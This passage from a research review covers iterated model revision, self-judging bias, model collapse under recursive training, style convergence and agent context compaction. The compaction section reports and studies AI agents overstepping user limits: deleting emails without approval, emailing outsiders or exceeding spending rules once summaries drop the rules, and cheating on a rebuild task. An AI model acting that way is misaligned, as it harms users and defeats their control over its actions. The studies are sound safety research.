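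The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its judge still scored the essays higher than people did, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. This is consistent with better models being better judges, though two models are too few to show a trend. Work on newer models has mostly tested related problems. For example, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that several judges without a reference answer overrated the programs they picked, and that a small change in wording could turn a judge from too strict to too lenient. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores for the polished abstracts may be similarly unreliable.

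### Overrating that grows

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work as rounds accumulate. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, listed the errors in their own translations and revised them for ten rounds. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. The model's bias over $n$ translations is the average amount by which its own score exceeds the true one:

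$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{own score}_i - \text{true score}_i\right)$$

The true scores came mostly from an automatic comparison with a reference translation, but a graduate student also scored a sample from three models. Measured against the student's scores, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 over ten rounds, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations hadn't measurably improved, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency.

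In one Yoruba sentence, a speaker describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that "have developed diabetes". A human scored it −11, and GPT-4 gave it the same score. After two more revisions, the translation said "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" and used "he elaborated" in place of "he added". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it 0, a perfect mark. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this failure more generally, noting that revision may only rephrase an error if the critic shares the misconception behind the draft.

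Some of the growth in bias would occur even if the model didn't favour its own work. Xu and colleagues accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If eleven versions are equally good and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring version will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. In a separate test, models picked the best of several of their own translations, and their bias grew with the number of candidates. Mixtral's bias was 12.4 with one candidate and 18.5 with 32.

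Selection can't explain the essay results, because the author's rewrite always replaced the previous draft. It also can't explain the results when models paraphrased another system's translations. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations, but their bias moved upwards after they paraphrased them, even though the paraphrases were worse.

An obvious remedy is to use a different model as judge, but this may not help if the two models are closely related. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites findings that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that any such loop needs evidence of quality independent of the score it is meant to raise.

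### What makes revision work

The same models that barely improve on their own can improve greatly when they are told what to fix. When Lee and colleagues told the models which checklist items they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% within five versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the full checklist without being told which items it had failed. When the feedback named only half of the items, models fixed those but still did poorly on the rest. These gains are somewhat inflated because the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, but they show that the models could make the corrections and that finding the faults was harder.

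A reference text can supply the missing information. Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's feedback on the translation about mice with feedback from a program that had the correct translation. The program gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. After two revisions, GPT-4's translation was "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic", and its score from human raters had risen from −11 to −1.

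Further revision can improve code when the model receives test failures to correct. *ATLAS* (2026) converts finished programs back into the intermediate form that a compiler uses, and passes any failures back to the model. The share of programs that ran correctly rose from 56.9% to 94.5% in five rounds, but only to 95.0% after two more. Over the first five rounds, the text's similarity to the reference version rose only from 50.9% to 51.4%, so a similarity score would have shown almost none of the improvement.

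A revision loop can also use tests to determine when to stop. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) examined code written by small models. When every program went through three rounds of revision, each round broke more programs than it fixed in nearly every set-up. In one set-up, the net losses in the three rounds were 6, 7 and 22 programs. When the loop stopped revising a program as soon as it passed its tests, the number of solved problems rose with more rounds, because the model could no longer break working code.

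This may also explain why an outside signal helped in *Self-Refine*'s mathematics task, while labeling a solution as wrong helped so little in *Contextual Drag*. A signal that identifies wrong answers lets the loop leave the right ones unchanged, so $b$ falls to zero even if the model gets no better at fixing mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, every solution in the prompt was wrong, so there were no right answers to preserve.

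Revising a text with feedback from an outside check improves only what the check covers. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) studied models that translate ordinary statements into formal logic and revise them using feedback from a program that checks proofs. A translation can pass the program's checks and still misstate the original. On one dataset, the third round of revision corrected no translations and made some correct ones wrong, although the program's results for the accepted versions never got worse.

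For ordinary prose, the nearest equivalents are a list of facts the text must keep, the source it summarises, or a reader's specific complaint. None covers everything, but each gives the model information that the instruction "improve it" doesn't.

### No more edits, or no more errors

A text that has stopped changing may still be wrong. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models revise solutions under greedy decoding and told them to reproduce a solution exactly if it needed no correction. Once a solution comes back unchanged, more passes of the same kind are useless, even if the solution is wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, 49% of first revisions changed nothing.

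Adding a separate critique before each correction raised the share of solutions that stopped changing from 23% to 69%, but it fixed fewer answers. A procedure can therefore appear more stable because it is worse at finding errors.

In one of the mathematics chains by Javaji and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 found the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. The problem was to find the smallest value above which a certain property always holds, and the correct answer was 14. Instructed to improve its solution, the model reached 14 on turn 3 and kept it through turn 6. On turn 7 it changed the answer to 15, which it defended for the rest of the chain. The last six answers matched but were wrong, so their agreement was not a sign of reliability.

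A model's decision to stop revising is weak evidence that a text needs no more work. In *RefineBench*, models typically stopped around the third or fourth turn, when even the best of them had passed less than a third of the problems.

When revision stops changing an answer, the method of Bilal and colleagues keeps that answer as one vote and uses the remaining computing time for a fresh attempt. On one mathematics benchmark, this was 3.1 points more accurate than stopping once the first four solutions had settled. With the same amount of computing, it matched plain majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and fell behind by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Across models and tasks, it did best where revision corrected more answers than it broke. Where the opposite was true, majority voting was 8.7 points better on average.

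## What changes when models are trained on rewritten text?

If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, rare content disappears and quality falls. In most experiments, keeping the original text in the training data keeps average quality from steadily declining. Some developers now mix machine rewrites of good documents into their training data, and this has improved their models.

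When the same model revises a text repeatedly, its transition probabilities stay fixed, and so do the attractors. Retraining replaces those probabilities with new ones learned from the old model's output. If a model usually shortens "mixture" to "mix", for example, its rewrites contain "mixture" less often. A successor trained on those rewrites becomes less likely to use the word in anything it writes, including first drafts. The version a chain settles on can therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

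### From church towers to jackrabbits

The experiment that made model collapse famous appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in July 2024, under the title *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate training text for the one after it, and repeated the process.

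The measure was *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. The models trained on generated text scored above 34 but still learned part of the task. Performance declined only slightly when each generation of models also received a random 10% of the original data.

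The damage is easiest to see in the models' output. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Because small models often repeat themselves, Shumailov and colleagues also ran the experiment with a penalty for repetition, but the later models did even worse.

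Researchers distinguish *early collapse*, when a model starts to lose rare content, from *late collapse*, when its output has little in common with the original data and often much less variety. Later generations of models also made errors that the first model would almost never have made.

The set-up probably sped up the loss, because the models generated their text with beam search. This decoding method keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step, so it favored common wordings before any retraining.

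### How a rare word disappears

Rare words can vanish even if every model learns its training text perfectly. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows this with *n-gram models*, which predict the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in the training text. If a word has frequency $p$ and the model writes $M$ tokens, each drawn independently, the chance that the word never appears is

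$$(1-p)^M$$

because all $M$ tokens have to be something else. A word with a frequency of 0.001 should appear once in 1,000 tokens on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For a word ten times as rare, the chance is 90%. For one ten times as common, it is 0.004%.

If the next model learns only from those 1,000 tokens, the loss is permanent. An *unsmoothed* model gives each word exactly the share it had in the training text, so a word missing from that text gets a probability of zero and can't appear in any later batch. Words that survive one generation can still be lost in the next. A word that starts at one in a thousand has a 53% chance of being gone after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

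A *smoothed* model assigns a small probability to words missing from its training data. Neural language models do something similar when sampling doesn't exclude unlikely words. A lost word can then return, but rarely.

Larger datasets protect common words but don't help with content that appears only once. If something occurs once in a million tokens and the model generates a million new ones, the chance of losing it is about 37%. Long phrases are especially likely to be lost because most of them are rare. Riis points out that an n-gram model often loses a phrase before it loses the words in it. The model then predicts from less preceding text, which makes distinctive prose more generic.

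### Drift and selection

Biologists call the equivalent process *genetic drift*. A rare gene variant can vanish from a small population because its few carriers happen to leave no offspring, even if the variant does no harm. Riis shows that word frequencies follow the same equations. Suppose each generation replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the public text with material from a batch of $M$ new tokens, and that $K_t$ of those tokens are the word in question. The word's share $\mu_t$ then becomes

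$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t + \alpha\,\frac{K_t}{M}$$

The expected value of $K_t/M$ is $\mu_t$, so the word's share stays the same on average. It varies randomly around that average with a standard deviation of $\alpha\sqrt{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)/M}$. For the one-in-a-thousand word with full replacement, that is 0.001, as large as the share itself. If only a tenth of the text changes, the standard deviation falls to 0.0001, and a word missing from the new batch survives in the old text.

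Drift therefore has no preferred direction, whereas in a chain of revisions a model's bias towards certain wordings moves the text towards them, as the learners' prior does in the iterated learning theorem.

Choosing which text to publish pushes drift in a particular direction. People publish only some of what models write, and editors, search rankings and automatic tests filter it further. Riis compares two publication rules for models that look several words ahead before choosing the next one. If the rule is to publish whatever they generate, the public text settles into patterns that a model with a short memory can reproduce, and looking ahead no longer helps. Longer patterns survive if the rule instead favors a quality that short-memory models can't produce.

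A filter can also reduce variety. Riis trained a three-word model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and ran it for ten generations of 120,000 tokens each. Without a filter, rare word sequences disappeared and the prose became more generic. Another version used a filter that favoured words from which the model could continue for several more steps using sequences from its training text. With this filter, the model used its full memory for longer, but the text became more repetitive.

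Riis's n-gram theory explains how rare content can disappear, but it can't be used to predict how fast this would happen in a large model trained on the web. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models obey n-gram equations.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original data after the first generation, which developers have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the data makes a difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. They then trained a new model either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus the previous training data.

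When each generation's synthetic text replaced the earlier training data, errors on the test stories rose with each generation. By the eighth, a 125-million-parameter model produced phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the synthetic text was added to the earlier data instead, errors stayed level or fell. Adding text also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested replacement sets that grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic text. Models trained on those sets still got worse, though more slowly.

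They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If $c$ is the error of the first model, trained only on real data, the error of the $n$th model is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

Under accumulation, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. Its noise is diluted by that factor, and squaring gives $1/i^2$. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's:

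| Training data for each new model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Growing set, all synthetic | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Original data plus all synthetic batches | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data limits the damage in this model but doesn't make synthetic data useful. A developer who kept the first model and ignored all later batches would have a lower error.

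Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*, which also studied regression. They found that a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even if as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. This can happen even if accumulating data keeps errors from growing without limit over many generations, which is the question Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied.

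Recent theory has added conditions to the optimistic result. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows, and even accumulating data works only under certain mathematical conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

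### Does filtering help?

Developers often filter synthetic text before training on it, but these replacement and accumulation experiments didn't include that step. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies retraining in linear regression and finds that filtering with an imperfect filter can improve the next model. Whether it does depends on the amount of synthetic data and on how strict and how biased the filter is.

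Experiments also support filtering. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases where training on a verified subset of the synthetic data worked much better than training on unfiltered synthetic data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset. A good filter adds information that the model lacks, as test results did when models revised code. But the new model also picks up the filter's blind spots. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a finding that biased selection can speed up collapse.

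### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on a model's average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four are based on its output: variety shrinks towards nothing, whole categories of content vanish or blur together, rare content disappears, or invented content appears. The eighth defines collapse as a change in how much a model gains from more data.

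The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because their definition included any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error stopped growing.

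Whether Shumailov and colleagues' experiment showed collapse also depends on the definition. As Schaeffer and colleagues read the preprint's results, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the word means the appearance of invented content, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely, because developers keep old data and improve its quality. They also think total collapse, with only one item left, would take an enormous number of generations. In the simple sampling model, that number grows in proportion to the dataset's size times its entropy, and they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. Schaeffer isn't neutral in this dispute, having also co-written *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*,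 but the inconsistent definitions of model collapse are a problem whichever side is right.

They do expect models to lose some rare content, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Average error is a poor measure of this loss because rare content contributes little to the average. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on a growing collection of face pictures, the error rose only slowly, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

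Researchers have since proposed more definitions of model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error much larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give. That comparison is sensible for a developer who can get more natural data, but for one who can't, the alternative is to train on the same text several times.

### Rewrites that improve training

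Many developers now rewrite part of their training data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of it to rewrite. The researchers had a model rewrite many educational web pages, each as a mathematical explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. They then trained new models on different mixtures of originals and rewrites. The computing budget covered both the rewriting and the training.

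A formula fitted to smaller training runs predicted that 32% rewritten text would be best for general text in the largest runs. Roberts and colleagues trained models with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites, and the 32% model did best. Its error was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on originals. Bits per byte is the average amount of information needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions.

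The new model also did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 collections of text, though it was trained with about a tenth of the compute. So the rewriter's ability isn't a strict upper limit on the new model's. But some of the gain probably came from the rewriter's own training data, which had better mathematics and code than the web pages did. For those two subjects, the best mixture at large budgets consisted entirely of rewrites.

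A second experiment removed most of this advantage. Roberts and colleagues started with 5 billion tokens of web text and used them to train a rewriter the same size as the final model. The only outside help was a set of 1,000 documents, rewritten by a stronger model, that taught the rewriter to follow the instructions. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best model trained on a mixture that included rewrites beat the best model trained on the originals alone.

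The comparison run repeated the same 5 billion tokens, and after about three repetitions its predictions of new text got worse. Rewrites therefore seem to help partly by presenting the same content in different words. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. On question-answering tests, training on the originals alone still worked better at small budgets.

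Other studies support mixing rewritten text with original text. Roberts and colleagues report that *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which trained more than a thousand models, found that the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, while rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found that, in Portuguese, rewriting helps most when the source text is already good. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a problem it calls template collapse and always mixes the rewrites with original data. It found no consistent advantage to using larger models for rewriting.

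These results are consistent with the collapse experiments because the procedures differ. Each rewrite starts from a human document, whereas OPT-125m wrote open-ended continuations. In the telephone-game experiment, models strayed furthest when they continued a text. The best general-purpose mixtures also kept many of the original documents. Roberts and colleagues tested only one generation of rewriting and measured average error, so their models could have lost rare facts without affecting the scores noticeably.

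### Authors and models changing together

People also learn from the text they read, which creates a slower loop. Writers pick up a model's phrasing, developers train the next model on what those writers publish, and the writers then use that model. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this loop mathematically. They represent an author's style as a set of frequencies for features such as word choices and sentence constructions. If $p_i^t$ is author $i$'s style at time $t$, $r_i$ the style the author prefers and $q^t$ the model's style, then

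$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^t + \alpha\left[(1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,q^t\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast the author's style changes, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards the model. The paper compares three scenarios. In the first, all authors share a model that never changes. In the second, they share a model that developers keep retraining on the authors' writing. In the third, each author has a personal model that learns partly from that author.

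With a shared model, each author ends up at $(1-\lambda)r_i + \lambda q$, where $r_i$ is the author's preferred style, $q$ is the model's final style, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the model's pull. If $\lambda$ is the same for all authors, the difference between two of them is $(1-\lambda)(r_i - r_j)$, which doesn't depend on $q$. Retraining therefore changes the style they move towards but not how far apart they end up. With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of the original difference remains with or without retraining. If the authors are weighted equally, the retrained model moves to the average of their preferred styles.

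Personal models preserve more variety. If a share $\rho$ of the text used to update each model comes from its own author and the rest from the whole group, the remaining difference is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2/3$, that is 75%. When $\rho = 1$, nothing is lost, because the model ends up with the author's preferred style.

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors who differed in how strongly they conformed. The diversity score, which is zero when all styles are identical, started near 0.175. It ended at 0.057 with the retrained shared model, 0.095 with partly personal models and 0.171 with fully personal ones. With the fixed shared model, it ended between 0.057 and 0.095. Retraining does reduce variety here, probably because the retrained model's style is in the middle of the group, whereas a fixed model can draw the authors who conform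 most away from everyone else.

They then let authors choose how much to conform. Under their assumptions, authors conform more than is best for the group, because each one gains from sounding clear and polished but ignores how much others value variety. This result depends on how the authors' styles are related. If two authors differ from the model in the same way, the other can become more distinctive when one conforms.

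These numbers aren't forecasts, because Thejaswi and colleagues didn't fit the model to real writers. They also assumed that each author's preferred style never changes. Sourati and colleagues' experiments show that one rewrite can narrow the range of styles, but they don't show whether writers come to prefer the result. If writers do, the differences between authors could keep shrinking even with personal models. Thejaswi and colleagues suggest following writers over time under each of the three arrangements, which could also show whether the writers' preferences change.

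## What is lost when an agent keeps summarising its own record?

An agent that repeatedly summarises its own record usually stays on task, but it often loses the user's rules about how to work and what to leave alone. It can also lose clues it hasn't made sense of yet. The losses build up because each summary starts from the previous one. Storing the rules outside the summary preserves most of them, and writing each summary from the full record recovers much of what the agent would otherwise lose.

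### How context compaction works

A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. An agent's history includes the user's instructions, the model's reasoning, and every command it ran with its output. A long task can produce a history of several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can hold. Accuracy also tends to fall as the input grows, even when the input still fits.

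The usual solution is *context compaction*, which replaces the history with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the standard procedure in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). After every turn, the harness (the software that runs the agent) counts the tokens in the history. When the count reaches a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far. It then starts a fresh context that contains only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The agent can still open any files it has saved to disk.

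When the context fills up again, the harness triggers another summary. By then the early history is gone, so the second summary is based on the first summary and the work since. An instruction from the start of the session lasts only if every summary keeps it. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping it, it would have a 35% chance of lasting through ten summaries (0.9¹⁰). Once it is gone, it can return only if the user repeats it or a file contains it.

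Shortening the context can also help. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* that compressing messages between agents can help weaker models by removing clutter, but can hurt stronger ones by removing information they would have used.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, posted that an AI agent had started deleting her email against her instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks before she connected it to her main one. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

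The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* makes clear that Yue herself supplied the explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the database entry says only that it tried to delete them. Both accounts rely on Yue's posts, so the incident plausibly illustrates what compaction can do but doesn't prove that compaction was the cause.

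Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a mailbox of 460 emails. They told the agent to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The context was compacted once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. In one session, the summary replaced the request for suggestions with a task to delete promotional emails and spam, and the agent deleted ten emails.

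The 100 sessions come from only 20 histories, each continued with five different phrases such as "Keep going", so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be. Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. Of the 25 sessions that continued from those five, 2 led to deletions, compared with 28 of the other 75.

When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of them, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time. Losing the rule therefore explains much, but not all, of the problem.

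### The task survives better than the rules

Compaction may do little harm to an agent's score on a long task. Salle and colleagues tested this in one harness, OpenCode, by having agents reproduce research papers, rebuild command-line programs and train small language models. They varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000, GPT-5.4 compacted its record about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At 380,000, both averaged two or fewer compactions.

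GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, was worse at reproducing papers when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The experiment used only a few tasks and ran each one twice per setting, so it could have missed modest effects on the other models.

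The rules of the task fared much worse. The instructions for rebuilding a program prohibited copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything that wasn't an original implementation. These rules appeared only once, at the start. Although the prompt for writing summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the summaries often left them out:

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
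|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Across the three models, the first summary in a run was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of that rise probably comes from a changing mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only about five compactions per run even at the lowest threshold, so the later figures mostly describe the two GPT models, which lost more rules from the start.

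Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast between scores and rules to what the agent can look up. It can reread its code to see what it has built, but the rule against using the internet isn't written there. The benchmark's tests check whether the program works, so they don't detect when a rule has disappeared.

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions between people and an AI agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a model judge checked whether the next summary still conveyed them. It found that 81% survived. The summaries lost 6 of 96 descriptions of what to build (6.2%), 14 of 39 instructions about how to work (35.9%) and 36.8% of limits on what to change. Instructions and limits were therefore lost about six times as often as descriptions, though the small counts make the exact ratio uncertain. A second model judge, from another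 company, found the same broad pattern.

It's less clear how much these losses changed the agents' behaviour. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost constraints that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that lacked it and 0.3% of those that contained it. Salle and colleagues caution that either difference could be due to chance. The models that lose the most rules may also be more likely to break them anyway. In 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs, Claude Opus 4.6 first cheated before any compaction, while the rule was still in view.

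### How many side constraints survive?

Wang and colleagues measured the loss under more controlled conditions. They define a *side constraint* as an instruction that governs how a model does a task and stays in force afterwards, such as to draft emails without sending them, use metric units or never write down the user's phone number. They took 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens from each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. They then added 15 constraints, one at a time, to the first user message of each history, which gave 750 combinations per setting for most of the summarising methods.

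On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints, but the rate varied widely. With one prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in the research histories and 7% in the chats. Two of the methods shortened the record without asking a model to summarise it. One kept only the last five turns and the other deleted less important tokens, and both lost practically every constraint placed at the start.

The chats were also an unusually hard test. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first as out of date. But the methods also lost constraints from real histories. Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that people had written in software issue reports, using the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues, and no method kept more than 29% of them.

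This is far below the 81% in the real coding sessions, partly because the two studies count different things. Over a third of the constraints Salle and colleagues counted described features to build, and constraints of that kind survive best. The studies also used different summarising models, and those in Wang and colleagues' study were mostly small and open. Neither figure is a general survival rate for user instructions.

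Summaries lose more of a longer history because they hardly grow with it. They were about 300 to 860 tokens long whether they covered 10,000 tokens or 100,000. In the tool-use histories, up to about 90% of constraints survived at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the best open-model method kept 36% of constraints placed at the start and 80% of those in the last user message. Marking a constraint as important or repeating it helped somewhat. With repetition, retention rose quickly over the first ten mentions and levelled off by around 30.

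Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model followed the constraints, by having it choose between one response that complied and one that didn't. They compared its compliance after compaction, $c_{\text{comp}}$, with its compliance when nobody had stated the constraint, $c_{\text{none}}$, and when the constraint appeared again right after the summary, $c_{\text{restated}}$:

$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{comp}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

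On tool-use histories, the best open-model method reached 60.7% compliance, which is 28% of the way from 46.1% to 98.4%. When the model was given the whole uncompacted history, it reached 65.1%, still only 36% of the way. So in this test, much of the problem came from the distance between the constraint and the question, and compaction made it only a little worse. Restating the constraint solved both problems.

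### What agents do once a rule is gone

A missing rule does no harm until someone asks for something it forbids. Every task in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) includes such a request. In one, the agent receives a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, works on other things for a while, and then gets a request to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Seven models did each of the nine tasks three times per condition, and a program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule.

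The models never broke a rule when they could see the full history. After one compaction, they broke one in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when nobody had given them the rule. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1.

Almost all the violations involved rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a required language for emails. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for actions that models often refuse without being told, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test built from such actions could therefore miss most of the problem.

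There is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. Three model judges re-scored 81 of the compaction episodes. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where the summary had kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary had dropped it. That comparison alone could reflect differences between tasks or models, but Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out and never when Chen put it back.

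Swapping summaries between models gave a similar result. On the organisational tasks, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of runs with its own summaries but 13% with GLM's. GLM broke them in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. They suggest that how well an agent follows the rules may depend on the model that writes its summaries, which needn't be the model that acts.

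Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary agents. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, 88% of summaries kept the rule, up from 23%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. But repeated compaction raised violations from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

### Losing what the agent hasn't worked out yet

A summariser can copy a user's rule because it is already a finished sentence. Zeng's experiment with work briefs showed that strong models can relay a list of such facts almost perfectly. Lessons from unfinished work are harder to pass on, because the agent may not yet know which observations matter.

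Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player must work out that the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt, or life, earns a score from 0 to 5. All six models in the study scored at least 4.6 when given a 300-character statement of the rules, so a note of that length can hold everything a player needs.

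In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The starting situation changed every time, so the notes had to convey rules and not just a sequence of moves. All six models learned less from the chain of notes than from the full history. After eight lives, the chain reached the level a single agent reached after 2.5 to 4.1 lives, depending on the model.

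Two further conditions separate the possible causes. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives and no note. In the other, it received a 300-character note, but the writer of that note could read the complete record. If $M$ is the score of the single agent, $F$ the score with the full record, $C$ the score with notes written from the full record and $R$ the score with notes written from earlier notes, then

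$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The terms on the right are the cost of changing the agent, of summarising once and of summarising repeatedly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost most, the average scores over the last four lives were:

| What the player has from earlier lives | Score (0–5) |
|---|---|
| Its own complete history ($M$) | 4.24 |
| The complete record of other agents' lives ($F$) | 4.29 |
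| A note written from the complete record ($C$) | 3.47 |
| A note written from the previous note and one life ($R$) | 1.65 |

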